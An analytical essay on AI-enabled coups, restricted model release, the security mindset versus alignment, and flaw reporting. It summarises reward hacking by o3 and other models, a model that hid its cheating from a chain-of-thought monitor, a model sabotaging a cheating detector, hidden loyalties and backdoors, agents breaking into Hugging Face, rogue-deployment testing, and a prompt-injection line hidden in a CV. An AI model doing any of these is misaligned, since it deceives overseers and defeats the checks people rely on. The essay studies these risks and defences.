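An AI-generated television presenter cannot stage a protest on air. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Two and a half years later Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters did not exist. In an interview reproduced in Meduza's *At the margaritas of madness* (2024), she said that artificial presenters were much cheaper than real people. Seva Gunitsky and Schneier link the two stories in "The AI Autocrat" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1 October 2026). The match is loose,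 because Ovsyannikova worked for another network and was not a presenter.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of informing on the others. A plot of 50 people stays secret with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, and a plot of five with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. Carlini argues similarly that a terrorist who wants to release a virus today needs helpers with different skills, any of whom might go to the police.

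AI that does whatever its user asks helps both small groups of officials who control the best models and small groups of criminals who can get hold of a good model. Restricting access to the models hinders the criminals but leaves the officials with an advantage nobody else has.

Some researchers on authoritarian government doubt that AI makes repression so easy. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, points out that a regime has to choose how readily its software flags people. In a hypothetical country of ten million people, 1,000 of them plotters, a system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would catch 990 plotters and accuse about 100,000 innocent people, many of whom would now have a reason to oppose the regime. A system that flags people less readily would accuse fewer innocent people but miss more plotters. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI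 is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also finds that the effects of AI depend on institutions and civil society, and do not simply favour autocracies.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI makes surveillance reliable, but a weaker one to Davidson and colleagues, because a backlash matters less to a ruler who no longer needs the people who are angry. A different gap in their argument is that planning and hacking are not enough to hold a city, so a plotter would still need soldiers until machines can do soldiers' physical work.

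A coup attempt could also turn into a loss of control. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters would have given them an excellent opportunity to seize control themselves.

### AI used inside companies

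Plotters inside an AI company would have access to its best models before anyone else. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research expect developers to use their most advanced systems on their own work first, including building better AI. A company that did this successfully could pull far ahead of its competitors and gather power without governments or the public noticing.

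The public learned of OpenAI's internal research model only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. There is no sign that OpenAI was using the model to gain power over anyone, but a company that was doing so would also be using a model that outsiders had never seen, which would make it harder for them to notice.

### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty secretly serves one person's interests, whoever is using it. For example, an executive could train a model to write good software for the defence ministry but leave a weakness that only he knows about. Davidson and colleagues treat this as one of the main routes to a coup and want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties.

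Security practitioners have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in a lecture. It concerns the compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into a form that a computer can run. Thompson's trick works like this:

1. He changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
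2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would see this change. So he also makes the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. He builds the altered compiler and then deletes the changes from its source code.

The source code is now clean, but the altered compiler will add the trick to every new compiler it builds from that code. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code that you did not totally create yourself.

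David A. Wheeler eventually demonstrated a defence, which is to compile the compiler's clean source code with a second, independent compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. If the two differ when they should match, something is wrong.

Nobody has an equivalent test for AI models. A model's weights have no readable source code, and two honest training runs can produce different weights, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. A hidden loyalty might also spread much as Thompson's trick did, since developers use existing models to write training material for new ones. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both models had started from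 the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. A preference for owls is very different from loyalty to a conspirator, but the result shows that reading the training data may not be enough to detect a hidden loyalty.

Audits can uncover a model's hidden goals when auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Outside auditors would often have only the fourth team's access unless the company granted them more, and the company's leaders may be the people the auditors should suspect.

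### Who should have a dangerous model

At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, security leaders from Google and Anthropic joined Schneier for a panel on releasing models that can both attack and defend, which AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* announced as "The Defender's Dilemma". The dilemma rests on three premises:

1. If a model can do serious harm, its developer should restrict what it does for the public and give full access only to selected users.
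2. Whoever selects the users gains power over everyone else.
3. If the developer publishes the model instead, attackers will get it too.

Anyone who accepts all three has to choose between two dangers. Three events from 2026 show how well they hold up.

The organisations selected for Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview used the model to find and repair many flaws in their own software, which is the intended benefit of restricting access. The restriction did less to hold back attackers, who by May could use the similarly capable GPT-5.5. Schneier adds that Aisle, a company in Prague, reproduced Anthropic's results with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and directs its work. Reproducing the results is less impressive than discovering them, because Aisle already knew that there was something to find.

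Carlini explains why it is hard for a developer to block harmful requests without restricting anyone's access. A request for a program that encrypts a whole hard drive could come from a careful owner or from someone writing ransomware. The model has no information about who is asking, so it must either refuse the owner or help the criminal. Checking who the users are avoids that problem, but then somebody has to decide who qualifies.

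On 9 June Anthropic released Fable, a constrained version of Mythos. Three days later, by Schneier's account, the US government classified it as a dangerous munition and barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone. Schneier mentions using Fable again in an essay he wrote in July, so the outage was temporary.

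This strongly supports the second premise, because a single order took a product away from all its users within days of its release. Nationality was also a poor basis for deciding who could use it, since the order would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a security team at a Canadian hospital.

Hugging Face met the same problem in July, when it needed help to analyse the attack on its systems. Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models were no use because of their restrictions on cybersecurity work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Schneier guesses that Hugging Face lacked special access because of its French origins, but he offers no evidence. OpenAI had turned off its filters for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while the filters on its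 public products hindered the people trying to respond.

Open release helped the defender in this case, and the attack came from OpenAI's own models. This doesn't refute the third premise, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Schneier says an open model cannot have guardrails. More exactly, its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to comply.

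The lesson of *Keys Under Doormats* also applies to a restricted model. A company that runs Mythos over the world's software ends up with a list of unrepaired flaws, and anyone who obtains the list before the repairs are done could use it to break into the affected systems. The National Security Agency kept a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and attackers soon used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England, and in NotPetya.

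The three premises leave out the options between restricting a model to a small group and releasing it to everyone. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most capable systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Clipper chip's split key was a similar safeguard, but both agencies that would have held the halves answered to the president. Sharing protects people only if at least one holder is independent enough to refuse. The same test applies to public AI, because a government that controls a leading model could also plot to seize power. A model like Apertus avoids that danger by being open to everyone, but this is harmless only while the model is not very dangerous.

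### Do controls on access work?

Schneier has doubted controls on AI since at least 2017, when he told AIwire that restricting research was easier when information travelled slowly, in books that foreigners struggled to read. In his July 2026 essay, he goes further and calls every attempt at control futile, including selected access, export controls on models and chips, kill switches, and a pause in research. Most such rules don't apply beyond a country's borders, and most have no effect on a model that people run on their own computers. He estimates that American companies lead by no more than a few months and cites Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that he says rivals theirs.

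He also thinks controls do harm, because a model cannot be good at defence without being good at attack. If models keep improving, attackers will use new models against software that older models wrote, so defenders need the newest models too. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills.

This is in some tension with his work with Sanders. In one July essay he asks states to regulate AI companies, and in another he expects the companies to use their money to make even national regulation ineffective. He can reasonably say that, unlike a ban on a model, a tax on computing in Ohio works whatever China does, but the companies would lobby against the tax too.

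A temporary restriction can be useful. Schneier concedes that a ban could briefly delay the problem, but he thinks the delay is worth little unless the world uses it to agree on what to do, and he sees no way for that to happen. Defenders can use the delay to patch software without such an agreement. Suppose they get a powerful model four months before attackers have anything as good, and immediately use it to find a widespread flaw and write a patch. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every month, about 6% are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If patching half of them takes a year, as it might at water plants, about 79% are still vulnerable.

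EternalBlue shows the limits of giving defenders a head start. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the tool became public and two months before WannaCry. Many organisations had still not installed it when WannaCry began. Restricted release most helps organisations that already patch quickly, though these include the cloud companies and software makers on which many others depend.

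Restricting access also limits the number of capable attackers. Intelligence agencies may already have good hacking tools, but small criminal gangs may not, and keeping a leading model from them for a few months could prevent a lot of theft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also publish the model later, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a developer who is unsure how dangerous a model is has good reason to start with restricted access.

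These arguments support a short restriction on a model that is clearly ahead of anything public, provided that the selected users can fix what it finds, which is less than governments and companies may want. Mythos's selected users could fix what it found, but the model was arguably not clearly ahead, at least once GPT-5.5 was on general release. The action against Fable cut off defenders and attackers together, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used the delay. Hugging Face, as the victim of an attack, needed a quick way to prove its identity and have the filters lifted. Under such a system, OpenAI or Anthropic would still decide who counted as a victim, even when the company's own models had done the damage.

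## The security mindset and the difficulty of alignment

A company can restrict who gives its model instructions, but it still has to train the model to pursue the intended goals. Some AI safety researchers think the history of computer security shows how hard this will be. Security practitioners have tried for more than fifty years to make computers do only what their owners want, and criminals still break into hospital computer systems.

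The argument starts from the security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail instead of how it is meant to work.

### Ants in the post

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a children's ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card to fill in with an address and send to the manufacturer. His friend was surprised that a company could post live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone he named.

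He thinks good practitioners see everything this way. A student on a security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then wondered who else could have driven it away. Schneier says engineers think about how to make things work. Several readers objected that good engineers constantly plan for failure, for example by choosing a bolt that will snap before an expensive casting does. Another reader put the difference in a way that seems fairer, saying that engineers mostly plan for failures without intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, while practitioners plan for somebody trying to cause one.

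### Fewer assumptions

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky divides the mindset into two skills. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000 to build advanced AI, and it later turned to studying the risks. The easier skill, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block them. The harder one is to design a system whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. His example is a computer that has to check passwords:

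1. A careless programmer stores the passwords in a file. Anyone who reads the file has them all.
2. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer has to be able to decrypt the file, so an attacker may trick it into doing so, or read the whole disk and find the key. Seven keys in seven places would add little, because someone who can read the disk can probably find all seven.
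3. A better designer stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results. A thief who steals the file still has nothing to type in.

The third design no longer relies on keeping the file secret, though Yudkowsky would still protect the file in case the hash has an unknown flaw.

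*Security Mindset*, a LessWrong reference page by abramdemski (2022), describes a good security argument as one with few assumptions, each very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something worth having. Each added assumption lowers the chance that all of them hold. If a design depends on 20 independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to be true, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With three independent assumptions at 99% each, it is about 97%.

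Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He once proposed measuring how quickly an AI system was improving and suspending it if it improved too much before a programmer could check. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, because the system ought to be safe at any speed. For the same reason, he would let an AI system use only methods its operator has approved, rather than any method the operator has not thought to forbid.

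It is hard to see how a developer would do this with a language model, and alignment has no equivalent of the hash yet. A programmer can state exactly what a password checker should accept, but nobody can list the approved ways to run a company's accounts.

### From security to alignment

The argument that alignment resembles security has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a system's safety depends on an untested assumption, a thorough search will often find a case where the assumption is false.
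2. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and a capable model searches for ways to reach its goals.
3. Developers depend on many assumptions they have not tested, such as that a model which behaves well under supervision will behave well without it.
4. An AI system will therefore not reliably do what its makers intend unless they design it so that its safety does not depend on those assumptions.

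The history of computer security mainly supports the first premise. For the second, Yudkowsky argues that practitioners' difficulties come less from an adversary than from something that selects for unusual behaviour. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), he adds that AI safety researchers deal with systems that may be smarter than they are and may optimise in unforeseen ways.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that alignment has to be designed for. Password hashing also has to be designed for, but a competent programmer can implement it in an afternoon. An argument that alignment is extremely difficult would also have to show that designing for it is difficult.

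According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that alignment shares "curses" with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors safely and securing computers. Engineers cannot reach a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a secure computer has to withstand the rare cases that attackers look for. The book presents alignment as having all of these problems at once. Its other two main reasons for thinking alignment is hard, according to the review, are that human values are a very small target among possible goals and that current training methods are bad at hitting that target.

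Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. But they are right that an analogy cannot establish how AI systems behave. Researchers can learn from computer security which problems to look for, but they then have to check whether AI systems have them.

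### Lessons from a security tester

A tester who writes as elspood has attacked and defended software for a living since September 2000. In a post also called *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022) argues that a system will fail in any way that nobody designed it to withstand. Developers on elspood's teams had to think of three ways to abuse every new feature. They might ask whether a customer who pays minus $100 gets a refund.

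Every year elspood tested the same organisation and found that attackers could still enter code into a form on its website and have other visitors' browsers run it. Each year the organisation wrote a more complicated filter to block the previous year's attack, and elspood found another way past it. The proper fix was to convert the special characters in users' input so that browsers would display the code instead of running it. This illustrates Yudkowsky's distinction. According to elspood, the industry needed many failed filters before it understood the fix, and alignment researchers may not get as many attempts.

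After years of work, elspood could find lasting solutions for about 80% of the flaws in web applications. Many of these solutions took dangerous functions away from programmers so they could not make those mistakes. AI developers would find this harder to accept, since they are trying to give their systems more abilities.

In the same post, elspood guesses that software security, which practitioners still have not solved, is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment. But in a discussion under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood calls alignment "oblique or orthogonal" to software security in many ways and can imagine researchers solving alignment first. If the problems are that different, the difficulty of software security is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

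Weak incentives also help explain the poor record of software security. The best predictor of security defects that elspood found was how strongly an organisation's leaders supported security work, and many leaders had little reason to support it. Thieves stole tens of millions of card numbers from the retailer TJX in a breach that became public in 2007, and the company's share price soon recovered. Some of the poor record therefore reflects how little companies tried, so it is a poor measure of how hard the problem was. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because an AI company would also bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

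### Does training think back?

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) makes the best-known case against comparing alignment to security. Pope, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, argues that training an AI system to have good values is unlike security because usually nobody is trying to defeat the training.

A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will before long block almost nothing, because attackers will study it and concentrate on the other 1%. But an alignment technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time would, in Pope's view, be very close to a full solution, because the mathematical procedure that adjusts a model's weights will not adapt to make the technique fail.

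He accepts that deployed models have adversaries, since users try to trick them into breaking their rules. But those attacks come from the users, and ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. He also does not think a model has to resist every possible trick to count as aligned. Enough pain or exhaustion could make almost any decent person behave badly, and what matters is that decent people try to avoid such situations. A model could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

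Pope also agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he argues that alignment would already have failed by then, and that the possibility of a hostile system in the future does not mean that researchers face an adversary in training today. He wants them to avoid creating such a system instead of looking for a technique that could withstand one. Yudkowsky shares that goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve. Pope points out that nobody would recommend the security mindset for bringing up children, the one case we have of people instilling values in a general intelligence.

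His 99% example depends on how often developers use the technique. If failures were independent, the chance that 100 training runs all succeeded would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. But the failures would probably be related, so a technique might work for a whole generation of models and then fail for the next.

The usual reply to Pope is that optimisation can exploit a flawed score without any malice. The procedure that adjusts the weights strengthens whatever earned a high score, including behaviour the developers would have rejected if they had noticed it. On this view, developers need the security mindset when they choose the score and the training data, before any adversary exists. Pope advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions, and he admits that this is not easy.

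### What models do with a flawed score

When Pope wrote his post, developers used fairly small amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. They have used much more since late 2024, and researchers have learned much about specification gaming.

In June 2025 METR reported many cases of AI models cheating on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it traced through the running test software to find the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. METR found this sort of cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of tasks but in under 1% on another. METR thought the likely reason for the difference was that o3 could see how the scorer worked on the first set. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it consistently answered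 no.

AI models can cheat very often when honest work cannot succeed. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated the cheating but also made honest work harder.

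These results support the reply to Pope. They also suggest that some remedies are ordinary engineering, as he expected. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it reported that, by its own measurement, they were 65% less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks prone to them.

The experiment that fits Pope's account least well came from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025. A model they were training on programming tasks had learned to make its programs quit before the tests could fail them. It often wrote out this plan in its chain of thought, where a second model could read it and catch the cheating. The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the score used to train the first model. The first model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans, and the second model could no longer detect much of the cheating.

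The researchers had changed the score, and training produced behaviour that did well under the new one, much as elspood found a way past each new filter. This happened without any intelligence plotting against the monitor.

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by keeping a test separate from training. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are misaligned, and a test flags nine of those and none of the aligned ones. If the developer discards the nine, one of the remaining 91 models is misaligned, or about 1%. If it instead trains the nine until they pass, some may become aligned and others may only learn to pass, and the developer cannot use the test to distinguish them.

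Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied whether specification gaming could produce the adversary that Pope describes. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and trained it on real programming exercises in which the cheats worked. After it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.

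The researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in normal training. One remedy was surprisingly simple, and practitioners have no equivalent for repairing a database. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

The attack on Hugging Face followed a similar course outside an experiment, because OpenAI's training had rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles. The incident also complicates Pope's claim that attacks on a model's good behaviour come from its users, since some of the pressure on the model came from other agents.

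Computer security is therefore a good guide to what happens when developers score the wrong thing, but it is less useful for judging how often a model that exploits its score will turn against its makers, or how hard that is to prevent. Evidence on those last two questions has to come from AI systems, and so far it mostly concerns models whose cheating people can still recognise.

### Tolerance for error

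Pope's second objection is that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, tolerate changes much better than ordinary code does. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network usually does little harm. Researchers can join parts of different models, or combine the changes from training on two separate tasks to get a model that is better at both. Similar changes would break a cryptographic procedure. For example, a password system adds random data, called salt, to each password before hashing it, so that a thief cannot use one precomputed list of hashes against every user. A programmer who adds the salt after hashing loses nearly all of this benefit.

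If a network's values are as robust as the rest of it, small mistakes in training should not ruin them. But a network that tolerates random changes may still fail when someone chooses the changes to fool it. An image classifier that copes well with random noise may mistake a panda for a gibbon after someone alters the picture too slightly for people to see. Researchers have proposed many defences against such adversarial inputs, and other researchers have repeatedly broken them.

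Training mistakes can be random or systematic. If human graders mark a random 5% of answers wrongly, the errors will mostly cancel out. If they consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will learn to sound confident.

Values can also be sensitive to seemingly small changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. This result makes Pope's examples of layers and joined models poor evidence about values, though the examples themselves still hold.

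### Failures that people remember

Critics of the security mindset on LessWrong argue that security culture rewards pessimism. People remember when a practitioner dismissed a flaw that criminals later used, but within a few years they forget warnings about flaws that caused no harm. Practitioners therefore have good reason to list everything that could go wrong, and someone who learns about computers from them will hear far more about failures than about systems that worked.

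One such system is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a security problem, even if nobody knows how to exploit it. The project says its standard installation has had only two holes that attackers could exploit over a network in a very long time. This is partly because that installation leaves most services switched off. Still, OpenBSD supports the claim that good security has to be designed for, and suggests that such design can succeed.

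Selective memory is a reason to distrust lists of incidents, including lists of AI models behaving badly, but it is less of a problem for studies that count every attempt. METR reported how often o3 cheated as a share of all its runs, so its figures include the 99% of runs on one set of tasks in which o3 did not cheat.

### One mindset or several

Arne Padmos argued in 2018 that there is little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like attackers. He proposed several attitudes instead, each suited to a different role in designing, building and running a system, and showed how teachers could plan courses around them.

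This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who suspects that many people will never acquire the deeper half of the mindset. His claim that people without it always fail to secure a complex system is hard to test, because anyone who succeeds can be said to have had it. PayPal's founders, for example, did not expect fraud to be one of their main problems, and the company survived largely because it became good at catching it. They may have had the mindset all along or learned it by losing money to fraud.

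The premises about search do not depend on the claims about psychology. Most programmers use password hashes without being the sort of person who would have invented them. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, distinguishes simple systems, whose builders can look up how others protect them, from systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices. Alignment is still mostly in the second group, so AI companies need people who can invent the equivalent of password hashing. If Padmos is right, the companies should not expect to find these people by looking for one type of mind.

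## How each field tests systems, reports flaws and investigates incidents

Programmers adopted password hashing after people spent years finding flaws in the alternatives and telling others about them. Software security now has a settled routine for reporting flaws. AI developers are still working out theirs, partly because a flaw in an AI model is harder to identify precisely.

### A flaw in a database

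Suppose a hotel's website searches its database for bookings under whatever surname a visitor types. A security researcher types `Smith' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after "Smith" ends the name, so the database treats the rest as part of its instructions. It looks for bookings where the surname is Smith or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so it returns every guest's details. Practitioners call this SQL injection, after the language used to query databases.

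The flaw then usually goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes down exactly what she typed, which gives the company that sells the booking software a working demonstration.
2. She sends it privately and agrees not to publish it for a while, often 90 days.
3. The supplier repeats the demonstration, finds the faulty line and rewrites it as a parameterised query. This sends the database the instruction and the surname separately, so the database never reads a surname as an instruction.
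4. The supplier or another authorised body gives the flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue that began in 1999, so that everyone can tell which flaw they are discussing.
5. The supplier publishes a patch, and hotels install it.

SQL injection remained a problem long after a complete repair was available. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* recounts that people first described the attack in the 1990s and that it peaked around 2010. Another decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults made it rare on websites. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the post in December 2025 because he kept meeting practitioners who expected the same repair to work on AI.

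### The same trick on a language model

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads. For example, a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. When a recruiter gives the model the CV and asks whether the applicant meets the requirements, the model approves him.

In both the hotel's case and the recruiter's, a program treats text as instructions when it should only have read it as data. A database handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query keeps them separate. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give priority to the recruiter or mark where the CV begins and ends. Both measures help, but the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data for them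 to enforce.

| Step | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Works every time | May work in some runs and not in others |
| Private report | Goes to the software's supplier | Could go to the recruiter's supplier, the model's developer or both |
| Repair | Rewrite the faulty line | There is no faulty line, and retraining may stop one wording but not the next |
| Public number | Covers named versions of a product | Other companies' models may behave the same way |
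| Patch | Each customer has to install it | The developer can update its own servers for everyone, but not copies that people have downloaded |

The first row shows why a reported flaw can be hard to confirm. If the trick works in 20% of runs, a developer who tries it five times has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of never seeing it work and closing the report. A repair is just as hard to confirm, because five failed attempts afterwards would prove very little.

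David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that has special access and can always be persuaded by a stranger to misuse it. He advises limiting that access, and passes on the rule that when a model reads something from a stranger, its privileges should drop to the stranger's. The recruiter's model could then score the CV but could not send interview invitations or open other applicants' files. The hidden text might still raise the score, and an organisation that cannot accept that risk should not use a language model for the job.

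Schneier and Raghavan (2026) are more optimistic in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, saying that models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Both views can be right, because a developer who cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 1% has made real progress, but an applicant who sends a hundred CVs would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

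In 2025 Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It would include a standard report form, legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith, and a way to send a report to every developer whose models may share the flaw. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets back the proposal on behalf of HackerOne. The company runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws and would probably gain customers if the proposal were adopted.

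The proposal deals well with the second and fourth rows of the table but does less about the third. Software researchers agree to delay publishing a flaw because a patch is coming, and the threat of publication pushes the supplier to finish it sooner. If no complete repair exists, publishing after 90 days gives attackers a method that still works, but never publishing removes the pressure on the developer.

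Outsiders also have little chance of reporting a flaw that appears only inside the developer's own systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported that its agents were leaving each other messages in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log every case of an agent acting against its users' intentions and investigate the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such cases.

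### What counts as evidence

Companies that run reporting schemes receive many claims about flaws that turn out to be harmless, so they ask for a demonstration, such as a copy of a guest list obtained through the flaw. Being used to such proof also makes many practitioners wary of warnings about things that no attacker has done yet.

AI safety researchers accept demonstrations too, but they also argue from trends in what models can do, experiments that deliberately put a model in a bad situation, and reasoning about systems that nobody has built. They do this because some of the failures they fear would be unrecoverable.

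Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from late 2025, shows how the first standard worked in practice. Schneier said he was not yet worried about AI's effect on cyberattacks. When people told an AI system to break into a network by itself, he said, the results were "not zero, but they’re not great". Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security firm ESET, thought models were far from acting without a person giving them a purpose. John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI, a researcher rather than a practitioner, argued from past losses. He said that even NotPetya, possibly the most expensive cyberattack ever, had not changed the world, and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

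Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The attack removed the doubt about whether agents were able to do this. Jánošík could still say that people had given the agents a purpose, since they were taking a hacking test, but no person chose the target. Halstead's point about damage still holds, because the attack cost far less than NotPetya. However, his figures come from a period when skilled attackers were scarce, so they will be a poor guide if AI makes those skills easy to obtain. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, had warned in the same article that systems this new had no record of past failures to consult, and that people might feel safer than they were.

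The doubters were reasonably accurate about the systems of 2025, and Schneier had said that AI would get better at attacking. He also changed his emphasis before the Hugging Face incident. In June 2026, after intelligence agencies in five countries had warned about models that hack on their own, he wrote that AI was removing the need for skill in cyberattacks. He considered the agencies' advice standard but newly urgent.

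A demonstrated exploit shows what attackers can do now. That is enough for a company that can patch within a week, but a hospital that needs three years to replace its old equipment has to forecast what attackers will be able to do by then.

Forecasts rarely identify what to fix. Someone who followed the trend in hacking scores could have told OpenAI to expect very capable agents by the summer of 2026, but would have had to examine the package server to learn that it could serve as a message board. A forecast is also harder to disprove than a claim that an exploit works, because the forecaster can keep postponing the predicted date.

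A staged experiment can turn a forecast into a demonstration. OpenAI ran ExploitGym for this reason, and the test itself did the damage.

### Red teaming and clean results

A company that hires a red team agrees in advance which systems the team may attack, on which dates and by what means. The testers act as a criminal or a dishonest employee would. If they reach a target such as the payroll, they report how they got there so the company can block the route.

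Red teams that test AI can play more kinds of attacker. They may play a user who wants help with a crime, a stranger who hides instructions in a CV, or the model itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run there without the company's authority. One of METR's testers, David Rein, worked inside Anthropic and looked for weaknesses a model could use.

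According to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), Rein found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs, and monitoring software that a model could easily trick. Any cybersecurity practitioner would recognise these as findings. He also found that the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and so could not do meaningful damage for now.

An ordinary red team would seldom offer that second finding as reassurance, because it assumes that competent attackers exist somewhere. For AI safety researchers, the attacker is a particular model, so they have to ask how competent it is, but the answer can go out of date quickly. Wiblin recorded his summary on 15 May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not refute Rein, because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test rather than set up on their own, but it involved several of the same skills.

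The fields also learn different things when a test finds nothing. If a red team spends two weeks trying to break into a bank and fails, the result shows only that the bank resisted that team for two weeks. Better testers or a third week might have changed the result, and nobody can quantify how likely that was.

AI researchers can repeat a test hundreds of times and calculate an upper limit on how often a system misbehaves. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without misbehaving. If its true rate of misbehaviour were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the trials rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day could pass every trial and still misbehave up to about 100 times a day.

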